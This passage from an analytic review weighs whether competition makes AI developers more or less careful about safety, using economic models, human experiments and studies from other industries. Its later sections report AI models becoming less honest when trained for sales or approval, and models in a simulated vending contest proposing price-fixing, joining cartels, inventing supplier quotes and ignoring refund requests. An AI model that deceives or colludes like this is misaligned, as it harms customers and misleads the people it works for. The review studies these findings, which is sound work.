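The larger the saving from cheating, the larger the premium has to be. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, describes sellers who are tempted to cut quality and take the gains before buyers catch on. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), gives the price that removes the temptation:

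price = c + r(c − c₀).

Here c is the cost of a good product, c₀ is the cost of the worst product a company can sell, and r is the discount rate. In the example, c − c₀ is 10, so the developer needs a premium of at least 1 at a discount rate of 10%, and at least 3 at a rate of 30%.

Hidden quality raises these figures. If buyers have only a chance d of discovering that the developer cheated, r/d replaces r in the formula. With a discount rate of 10% and a one-in-four chance of discovery, the premium has to be at least 4. If faults instead take five years to come to light, the developer can save 10 in each of those years, and the premium has to be at least about 6.1 to deter cheating. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of what buyers find hard to detect even after purchase.

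A minimum standard makes reputation work better. If the law required tests costing 5, the developer could save only the other 5 by cheating, and every premium in the example would halve. The rule thus makes honesty cheaper to maintain, although supporters of markets sometimes treat safety rules as a substitute for reputation. But the rule also bans cheap products that some customers would have preferred.

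Reputation can still reward careful companies when buyers are poor judges of quality. In *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983), buyers judge quality imperfectly even after using the product, but careful companies end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied. High fixed costs can also raise quality, and frontier AI has very high fixed costs. But *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) finds that reputation always works imperfectly, because it rewards good quality only after a delay.

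Matters are worse if buyers cannot tell one seller from another. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains this with used cars. Suppose their quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is then worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Yet if the price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on sale has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them and the average falls again. Because the average car on sale is worth less to buyers than its price, whatever the price, no cars are sold.

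An AI developer can change the quality of what it sells, unlike the owner of a used car. But if customers pay every developer according to the average safety of AI products, most of the benefit of one developer's testing goes to its rivals. This could happen when an app's users don't know which company's model it runs on, because a scandal would then make them distrust AI in general.

Guarantees, brands and independent testers can help buyers tell good sellers from bad ones. Akerlof warns that such private institutions can themselves become concentrations of power. If customers trusted only one or two of the independent AI auditors that Verdon expects, those auditors would have much of the power over AI products that he wants to keep from regulators.

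### Harms larger than the company

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and might spend too little on making it safe.

Suppose an AI developer is worth $10 billion and its model could do $100 billion of damage. The developer can reduce the chance of this from 0.3% to 0.2% by spending $20 million. The precaution is well worth the money, since it prevents $100 million of expected damage. But the developer would lose only its own $10 billion in a disaster, so the precaution is worth just $10 million to it. It therefore skips the precaution, even if the law would hold it responsible for all the damage.

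Shavell finds that when companies must pay for any harm they cause, those with more assets take more care, and those with very few take none. This is a problem for decentralization, because ten small developers may each ignore a danger that one developer worth $100 billion would have paid to reduce. Reputation has the same limit, since a company can lose no more than its good name is worth, however many people it harms.

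Whether a developer takes a precaution also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, even a careful developer pays for accidents. Taking the precaution costs $20 million and leaves an expected liability of 0.2% of $10 billion, or $20 million, for a total of $40 million. Skipping it leaves an expected liability of $30 million, so skipping is cheaper. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer pays nothing for accidents, so it compares the $20 million precaution with the $30 million expected liability and takes the precaution.

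This gives some support to Depp's preference for fault-based liability, though he doesn't use it. However, a court would have to know what counts as proper care, which is hard when specialists disagree about how to make AI safe. Careful companies also don't pay for the accidents that still happen, so they may build systems whose risks exceed their benefits.

Insurance solves less of the problem than Depp hopes. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell shows that companies with few assets may therefore choose to buy no insurance. When companies do buy it, its effect on how careful they are depends on what the insurer can observe. The insurer can easily check whether a factory has installed a safety device, but may not know how well the staff are trained. If the insurer can't tell careful customers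 from careless ones, insurance may make customers less careful.

### One provider and many competing firms

Most businesses that use AI buy access to somebody else's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation.

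The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training, using data from their work, before they compete for customers. More training always reduces accidents, but each addition helps less than the one before.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more holidays, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Taking those customers benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole, so competing agencies invest more in safety than a cartel maximizing their joint profit would.

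Tsoy's formulas show by how much. Let m be the number of agencies, and let s, between 0 and 1, measure how similar their holidays are. A competing agency values a reduction in accidents more than the cartel would by a factor of

(2 + s(m − 2)) / (2 − s).

With five agencies and s = 0.5, the factor is 3.5/1.5, or about 2.3. If doubling the safety training halves the cost of accidents, each agency gives its model about 1.5 times as much safety training as a cartel would choose.

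The agencies compete to take customers from their rivals, and accidents make that harder. The teams in Armstrong's race also compete with one another, but to finish first, which rewards speed.

However, adding competitors does not always increase safety. When more agencies share a market, each sells less and gains less from preventing accidents. With the same numbers, going from two agencies to ten reduces the training of each agency's model by about a third, as long as the agencies do some of the training themselves. With enough agencies, the trend can reverse, because the provider's safety work benefits all of them and the provider can collect a fee from each.

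The provider may still invest too little in safety, because it pays the full cost but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. The agencies would collectively gain by paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately. They may make up the shortfall with their own training, but then each pays for work the provider could have done once for all of them.

Tsoy also considers who should be liable for accidents. Moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider has no effect except that the provider charges the agencies higher fees. Adding new liability increases safety if training can prevent most accidents, but otherwise it may mainly reduce profits and leave less to invest.

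An agency that could switch to an open-weight model can negotiate a lower fee with the provider, which by itself leaves safety unchanged. If the agencies actually switch, their chatbots generally end up with less safety training, because they no longer benefit from the provider's work.

These results concern frequent, fairly small accidents, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. Tsoy assumes that the agencies pay for what goes wrong and that more safety training never makes the chatbot less useful. Tsoy also assumes that AI gives no agency enough of an advantage to drive the others out of business, while the racing models assume that the winner gains a great deal. The benchmark of industry profit leaves out harm to customers that the agencies don't pay for, so agencies that exceed it may still do less for safety than the public needs.

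### When fear of disaster slows two rivals

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from a complete pause to full speed. The leading firm's capability is the capability frontier. A safety threshold, which represents how much capability people know how to handle, rises at a constant rate, slower than the firms' full speed. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold.

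The race has no finish line. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves by increasing their capabilities in step with the threshold.

What they do depends on the hazard, the yearly rate of disaster while the frontier is above the threshold. Let g be the threshold's speed as a fraction of full speed. Let α be the growth in a firm's profits from a year of its own progress at full speed, and β the loss from a year of its rival's. If the hazard is the same however far above the threshold the frontier is, there are three regions:

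| Hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race, but not pace |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either race or pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pace, but not always race |

Suppose α is 30%, β is 20% and the threshold moves at half of full speed. The dividing lines are then 5% and 15% a year. Below 5%, racing adds more to both firms' profits than the danger takes away, so neither will hold back. Above 15%, a leader gains by pausing at the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slows down.

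Between 5% and 15%, both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down has to trust its rival to stop racing once the rival has caught up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's calculations, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off, but that is enough to make it race. If both firms are already pacing, the threat of an endless race can keep them pacing, as in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game. Rivalry then helps enforce restraint, because the threat comes from a competitor.

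Faster progress in safety lowers both dividing lines. If the threshold moved at 80% of full speed, they would be 2% and 6%, because firms would gain less from racing. A patient firm also has more reason to hold back when the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, because it gives more weight to dangers later in the race.

Whether the leader slows down depends on how far safety has fallen behind. If the gap is large, the leader would have to give up years of growth while safety caught up, and the danger would continue in the meantime. It therefore keeps racing, although it would have been willing to pace if the firms had started closer to the threshold. A company that plans to slow down once its models become really dangerous may find that doing so is no longer in its interest.

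### Progress behind closed doors

In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, each firm immediately sees how capable its rival has become. They then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases its AI model after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the delay and keep it even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. A longer delay makes cheating more profitable.

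How much delay the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard. In the example with dividing lines of 5% and 15%, suppose the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then implies that at a 6% hazard, restraint breaks down once a firm can hide its progress for more than about a year. At 10%, restraint survives delays of up to almost six years. Above 15%, the firms can keep pacing however long the delay, but with any delay they may also end up racing because each expects the other to.

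This is a practical problem because Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting how far internal models have advanced. This would help a company that wants to be careful prove to its rival that it had not sped up.

### What can reverse the effect of competition

Competition can make the same developer more careful about one danger and less careful about another. Suppose testing a model costs a developer 10 in money and lost sales. If it has rivals, the head start they gain during testing costs it another 10, so it runs the tests only if they would save it more than 20.

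| | One developer | Several developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | 10 | 20 |
| Loss from faults that customers notice | 8, so it skips the tests | 40, so it tests |
| Expected loss from a disaster that customers can't foresee | 15, so it tests | 15, so it skips the tests |

Competition raises safety if customers notice faults, because they can switch to a competitor. If customers can't foresee a disaster, competition gives developers no extra reason to test, but they still lose out by releasing late. The reputation models and Tsoy's agencies resemble the first case, while Armstrong's and Gan's races resemble the second.

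The value of a head start can change either result. If a head start were worth 35 instead of 10, testing would cost 45, and the developer with rivals would skip it even though its customers notice faults. If a head start were worth only 2, testing would cost 12, and the developer would test for the disaster too.

A developer's incentive to test also depends on who bears the harm. The 15 in the table is only the developer's own expected loss. If two-thirds of that loss fell on strangers instead, the developer would count only 5 and skip the tests with or without rivals. Breaking up a monopoly would then not weaken that developer's incentives further, but keeping the monopoly wouldn't protect anyone either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms hold back only because a disaster would end their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about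 the losses to society.

Finally, a developer responds to the level of danger it believes it faces. In the example above, two firms facing a true hazard of 20% a year would have good reason to pace themselves, but they will race if both think the hazard is 3%. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms agree about the hazard. If only one firm thinks it is 3%, that firm will still race, and once it is ahead it sets the frontier for both. With more developers, it is more likely that at least one is this optimistic.

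## Experiments on competition and risky or dishonest behaviour

Experiments can show whether people and AI systems respond to competition as the economic models predict, although the stakes are small and the situations artificial. Researchers have tested whether competition makes people less moral, how people behave in a simulated AI race, and what happens to language models trained to win over an audience.

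### Does competition make people less moral?

In an experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech, people could give up money to save the life of a mouse. More did so when deciding alone than when trading in a market. Later experiments with other designs gave conflicting results.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, suspected that findings on whether competition affects moral behavior depended on the design of the experiment. They invited research teams to design their own online tests of the question, received 95 designs and ran 45 of them. In each one, some people competed and a control group did not. In total, 18,123 people took part, about 400 per design.

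The designs varied widely. In one, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10p for each correct answer they claimed, and competitors earned another 70p if they reported a higher score than a rival. The researchers measured how much people exaggerated. In another, 25 people competed at a computer task for a £10 prize, then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

On average, competition made people behave slightly worse. The effect was −0.086 in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical variation among individuals. With an effect this size, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 52% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.144 to −0.027, so the effect is probably real, but it is small even by the standards of psychology.

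The results differed much more between designs than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in about 30% of designs. A team that ran only one of the 45 designs, chosen at random, could expect a result anywhere between −0.477 and 0.308. A single experiment is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

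The cause of the differences is unclear. In 26 of the designs, behaving badly helped people win, as cutting safety does in the racing models. These designs did not produce clearly worse behavior than the other 19, although 45 designs are too few to rule out a difference.

The average also depends somewhat on which designs are included. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect. In four designs, the share of people who dropped out differed between the two groups, and without those four the average shrinks to −0.066. Everyone took part online and competed against strangers. The tests measured honesty and generosity, which are only loosely related to how much risk a company will accept.

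### A two-player AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested risk-taking more directly by pairing people online and asking each to act as a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so a typical game had nine or ten.

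Players earned points worth 2p each. If both chose Safe, each got 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, which the players shared if they tied.

Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% cap had a 30% chance of losing everything they had earned.

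A nine-round game with the 90% cap shows how strong the temptation was:

| | Average earnings per player |
|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | £1.18 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | £0.14 |
| One player chooses Unsafe once, the other never does | £1.99 for the first, £0.17 for the second |

The two players did far better if both were careful than if both hurried. But a player could finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize with a single Unsafe choice, which carried only a 10% risk. Each player therefore had a strong reason to be slightly less careful than the other, as in Armstrong's race. In the version with the 10% cap, however, a pair that always chose Unsafe would earn slightly more than a pair that always chose Safe.

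The main analysis covers 338 people. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses. They expected players to choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and people's general attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played. The results supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

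Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing these results, and players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. It is unclear whether the lower risk was the reason, because the versions ran on different dates and drew different people. In the 10% version, 69% of players were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk attitudes, the difference between the versions was no longer statistically significant.

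The study's best-known findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. The strongest is that players tended to copy a rival who had chosen Unsafe. In one of the simpler analyses, a rival's Unsafe choice more than doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe in the next round. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe choice would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one.

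The finding in the title, that falling behind drives people to choose Unsafe, has weaker support. It applies when both players have just chosen Safe, and it is barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often than players who were behind. In the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, the effects of copying and falling behind both narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold.

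Players may also have copied each other less than they appeared to. If one player always chooses Unsafe and the other copies, each player's choices predict the other's, although only one of them is reacting. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their results don't establish cause and effect.

The largest limitation is that the competition never varied. Every player had one rival and the same prize, so the results don't show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without a rival. They might have done it just as often, since Unsafe paid more in every round. The risk fell entirely on the player who took it, so the game may understate the problem with developers whose models could harm strangers. It may also overstate the problem, because the players had no customers to lose and no way to make an agreement.

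### Language models trained to win an audience

Companies also compete by training AI to persuade people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects a model's honesty. They trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

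For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then played 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who each picked a favorite. El and Zou trained the first model to produce more text like the winning version. In a second method, called text feedback, the first model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

To measure misbehavior, the researchers gave GPT-4o each text and its source with a yes-or-no question. For sales, they asked about conduct that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive business practice. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. For elections and social media, "disinformation" meant any number that was not in the source. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing, while the article said at least 78. They also asked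 about populist language and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts.

El and Zou checked 20 of GPT-4o's answers to each question by hand. They agreed with 18 of the 20 on every question except the one about encouraging dangerous acts, where GPT-4o missed four of the ten cases they found.

These are the results for text feedback. The third column shows how often the audience preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

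| Task | Model | Preferred to untrained model | Share of texts flagged, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% → 7.2%; populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4%; populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
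| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8%; dangerous acts: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5%; dangerous acts: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Misbehavior rose in most cases. The paper's summary combines results from two different versions of Llama when it reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing. The version with the 6.3-point gain had only 5.7% more misrepresentation, and the 14% increase in the other version amounts to about three more flagged pitches in a thousand. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where about 49 of 1,024 contained an invented number after training, up from 17, while Llama's posts became more accurate.

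The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly. Qwen's selling improved much more with this audience than with the first, but its misrepresentation rose less. This is some evidence that deception was not the main reason the pitches worked.

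Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained one's, in 56% of 925 choices. But neither they nor the simulated shoppers could buy the product, find a false claim and send it back. The experiment therefore represents a market in which buyers never discover faults, where even the reputation models predict cheating. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented facts.

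The experiment doesn't vary competition either. Both versions of each text came from the same model, so training meant choosing the more popular of its two attempts. The results are evidence about training AI for approval. Competition may encourage such training, but a monopolist that wanted people to buy more could do it too.

### Later tests on newer models

In the closest later test, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026, *Used Car Salesbots?*) had AI buyers and sellers bargain over groceries such as rice and cooking oil. Another model rated their honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being helpful even against their own interest.

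All five models tested without further training scored below 2. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1.11 and GPT-5.5 about 1.36. Their misleading claims didn't help them much, since an agent that knew both sides' price limits usually got a worse deal than one that knew only its own.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to earn more from each deal. The trained sellers got better prices, but their honesty score fell by up to 0.72, although the training never directly rewarded deception. In one version, the average price was higher than the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money. When the same model learned to play both roles, it closed fewer deals and the two sides together were worse off.

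This supports El and Zou's finding that training for profit can make a model less honest. But the buyer and seller bargained over one bag of rice, and the buyer had no rival seller to turn to, so the experiment lacked the pressure that optimists rely on.

The effect doesn't always appear. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, did not clearly change how often the model deceived people. Another version lied less after training aimed at honesty. A developer willing to pay for such training can therefore train against the problem.

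Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has tested newer models in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which they run competing vending businesses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices when it played against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

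Misconduct did not always lead to higher profits. In an earlier contest, Claude Opus 4.7 invented price quotes when negotiating with suppliers and ignored hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices, refunded every customer and made more money, though it joined price cartels.

These contests have real rivals, unlike El and Zou's training, and they show that models facing similar competition can behave very differently. Their behaviour therefore depends a lot on how the developer trained them. But Vending-Bench Arena measures how AI behaves as a competitor, not how much safety work competing developers do.

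### From participants to companies

None of these experiments studied a company. Huber and colleagues' results are good evidence that competition has a small average effect on ordinary people's honesty and generosity. The race game suggests that people may match a rival's risky choices, but this still needs a planned test. The experiments on trained models show that a company can unintentionally make its AI less honest by rewarding it for sales or approval.

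Competition could be less dangerous among companies than among participants playing for £2, because companies have lawyers, safety staff and lasting reputations to protect. But it could instead be more dangerous, because companies also have investors demanding growth and a chance of winning a market worth billions.

A small average effect could still matter a great deal in a race. If the least careful developer sets the pace for everyone, its behavior matters more than the typical competitor's. Competition could be dangerous even if it changed only one developer in ten, by making it skip its tests. Likewise, customers could prevent most of the harm by reliably abandoning that developer. Experiments that report only averages cannot distinguish these cases.

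### A direct test of the race to the bottom

Researchers could test for a race to the bottom with a modified version of the race game. Some pairs would choose Safe or Unsafe separately, as before, while others would have to agree on one binding choice. If the pairs who chose separately picked Unsafe more often, the difference would directly measure the race to the bottom. A third group could play alone for the same pay per step, to show how much of the risk-taking depends on having a rival.

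The experiment should also vary who gets hurt. In half of the games, a setback could destroy a bystander's earnings instead of the player's. Pessimists would expect separate players to take the most risk in those games. Other versions could increase the number of rivals from one to four while keeping the prize the same, since the theoretical models make conflicting predictions about the effect of adding rivals.

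A fair test of the optimists' argument would need customers in some of the games. Each round, other participants could choose which player to buy from, with or without seeing each player's record of setbacks. Optimists would expect rivalry to make players safer when customers can see the record. If rivalry made players more reckless even then, market discipline would have failed under favorable conditions.

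A similar experiment would work for language models. Researchers could train one copy of a model to outsell a rival and another to reach a fixed sales target, then compare how often each one lies. They could repeat this with simulated customers who stop buying when they discover false claims.

In such tests, a simple comparison would need about 2,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Huber and colleagues' average. Each group would be several times larger than the race game's entire sample. Researchers would also need to run several versions, because results vary so much between designs.

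## What competition did to safety in other industries

Companies in older industries have competed for decades, with far more at stake than players in an online game. Economists have measured the effect of competition by comparing markets with many competitors to markets with few, or by following an industry before and after a government opened it to competition. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of competition as well as experiments do, because competitive markets also differ from others in unrelated ways.

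### When customers want a lenient inspector

New York requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state sets the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less. But most of them also repair cars, and a driver who comes back for repairs is worth far more than the test fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed the test were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

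Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They compared each garage's pass rate with its number of rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. In the simplest comparison, each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. The increase was slightly larger when they adjusted for each car's model, age, mileage and neighborhood. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means that for each extra rival, a garage passed about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

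Crowded areas might have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, but three further comparisons point to fraud:

- Some garages tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Nearby rivals did not make them more lenient.
- Cars built before 2001 were easier to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets the car's self-checks. The test allowed older cars two incomplete checks and newer cars only one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones.
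- Rivals also had almost no effect on the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

New garages responded to rivals much more strongly than established ones did. Many had little future business to protect, since about three-quarters of them closed within two years, and reputation theory predicts that firms in that position will cheat. The first rival had the largest effect, but pass rates kept rising until a garage had about six rivals.

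Drivers had no reason to complain because they got the certificate they wanted, but everyone nearby breathed the carbon monoxide and the chemicals that form ozone.

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. Investors rely on their ratings of how likely a company is to repay its bonds, but the company pays for the ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

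*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others to study how the two older agencies responded. When Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, about one company in five got a rating one step better. Adjusting for each company's finances reduced this to about one in nine.

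The ratings also became less informative. In one calculation, companies with a low "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a good rating where Fitch had a small market share, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was large. Investors bore the cost of inaccurate ratings, and they might not discover a mistake for years, because many bonds aren't due until ten or twenty years after they are rated.

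Becker and Milbourn tested whether the older agencies looked careless only because Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict. They found that companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others. They concluded that competition had reduced the future profits that give an agency a reason to protect its reputation, as Klein and Leffler's theory would suggest.

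Their result is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) used a different method to account for other factors that might have driven both Fitch's growth and the ratings, and found no relationship between the two. Studies of government debt also have mixed results. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that the ratings of Moody's and Standard & Poor's rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after another agency, DBRS, did.

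Becker and Milbourn also mention two cases in which competition improved judgments. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered the market, and stock analysts did better work when they had more rivals. Investors pay indirectly for the analysts' advice and soon find out whether a short-term forecast was right. Competition among people who judge quality may work well if the users pay for the judgments and learn of mistakes quickly.

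### English hospitals before and after fixed prices

In the 1990s, the British government made English hospitals compete for contracts from health authorities and some family doctors, who bought care for patients. Hospitals and buyers negotiated prices. Buyers could compare prices and waiting times, but the public could not see each hospital's death rates until 1999.

In a 2008 article on this period, Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage compared hospitals that had many potential rivals with hospitals that had few, using deaths after a heart attack to measure quality. Competition shortened waiting times but raised death rates, apparently because hospitals improved what buyers could see at the expense of what they couldn't.

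From 2006 the government tried a different kind of competition. Patients could choose among several hospitals, and each hospital received a fixed price for each type of treatment, so hospitals could no longer compete on price. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper compared areas with many hospitals within patients' reach to areas with few, before and after the change. In their 2013 article, they found that where competition was stronger, death rates fell more, patients went home sooner, and costs did not rise.

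Allyson Pollock and other critics disputed findings of this kind in The Lancet. An ambulance usually takes a heart-attack patient to a nearby hospital, so these patients did not choose their hospital, and heart-attack treatment was changing during the same years. Defenders of the research replied that heart-attack deaths indicate how well a hospital is run overall. Gaynor and colleagues had also found that deaths from all causes fell. That answers part of the objection, but the method is still valid only if city hospitals, which have the most rivals, would otherwise have improved at the same rate as rural ones.

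The two periods suggest that competition can harm patients when hospitals compete on price and buyers can't see quality, and may help them when prices are fixed. But fixing the price doesn't always make competition safe: New York also fixed the price of an emissions test, and garages competed by passing cars that polluted too much. When the price is fixed, sellers compete on what customers value, which is usually survival for a patient but a passing certificate for the owner of an old car.

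### How quickly software companies fix known flaws

When someone finds a security flaw in software, the company that sells the software has to write a fix, called a patch. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) studied flaws that affected several companies' products at once, to see whether a company releases a patch faster when customers can compare it with others that have the same problem.

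An earlier version of *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010) found that competition brought patches forward by 52 days on average. It also found a separate effect from the threat of attack. The first company to release a patch reveals the flaw to attackers, so every other company that shares the flaw needs to hurry, even if it sells a different kind of product and its customers wouldn't switch to the first company. That threat brought patches forward by about 24 days. Companies with larger sales also patched faster. The 2010 journal version again found that both rivals and companies in other markets affected patching times.

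Customers can judge a late patch well because they know the flaw exists, can see that a rival has fixed it, and are among those who will suffer if an attacker exploits it before the patch arrives. Patching is probably the closest any of these industries comes to the optimists' account of market discipline.

But more competitors don't always lead to faster patches. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) examined 586 flaws in web browsers from 2007 to 2016. Browser makers responded faster when a few companies held most of the market, although less so if one company was too dominant. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) reached the same conclusion with data from 2009 to 2018.

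Jo's 2017 paper explains this with a model of free software, in which companies earn advertising money from each user and attract users only by being more secure. If there are *n* equal companies and a share *B* of users never switch, each company chooses a level of security proportional to

√(1 − B) × √(n − 1) / n.

If every user is willing to switch (*B* = 0), a monopolist provides no security because it can't gain any users. The formula gives a security level of 0.5 for each of two companies, 0.43 for each of four, and 0.3 for each of ten, because each company gains less from further spending when it shares the market with more rivals. Loyal users also weaken the incentive. If 64% of users never switch, each company provides only 60% as much security as it would if all of them were willing to.

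Both results could be right, because Jo measured how concentrated the browser market was, while Arora and colleagues counted the companies that shared a flaw. A company may need at least one rival to stay alert, but not ten. Jo also studied free browsers, while Arora and colleagues studied a wide range of software from 2000 to 2003.

A company that fixes flaws quickly may still have released a product with many of them. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents a theoretical model in which the company offering more value to customers releases its software earlier, and with more bugs, when it has a competitor than it would as a monopolist. The company makes up for the bugs with better patching. This is a reasonable way to sell a word processor if nobody suffers serious harm before the patch arrives.

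People can be harmed even when a software company releases a patch in time. Jo describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which hit English hospitals and many other victims. Microsoft had released the necessary patch two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it.

### When an accident stops the income

Until the late 1990s, American utilities owned the country's nuclear reactors and charged regulated prices that covered their costs. Several states then opened their electricity markets, and about half of the reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would compromise safety to save money. The nuclear regulator's research office had Bier, Joosten and colleagues examine how deregulation might affect safety.

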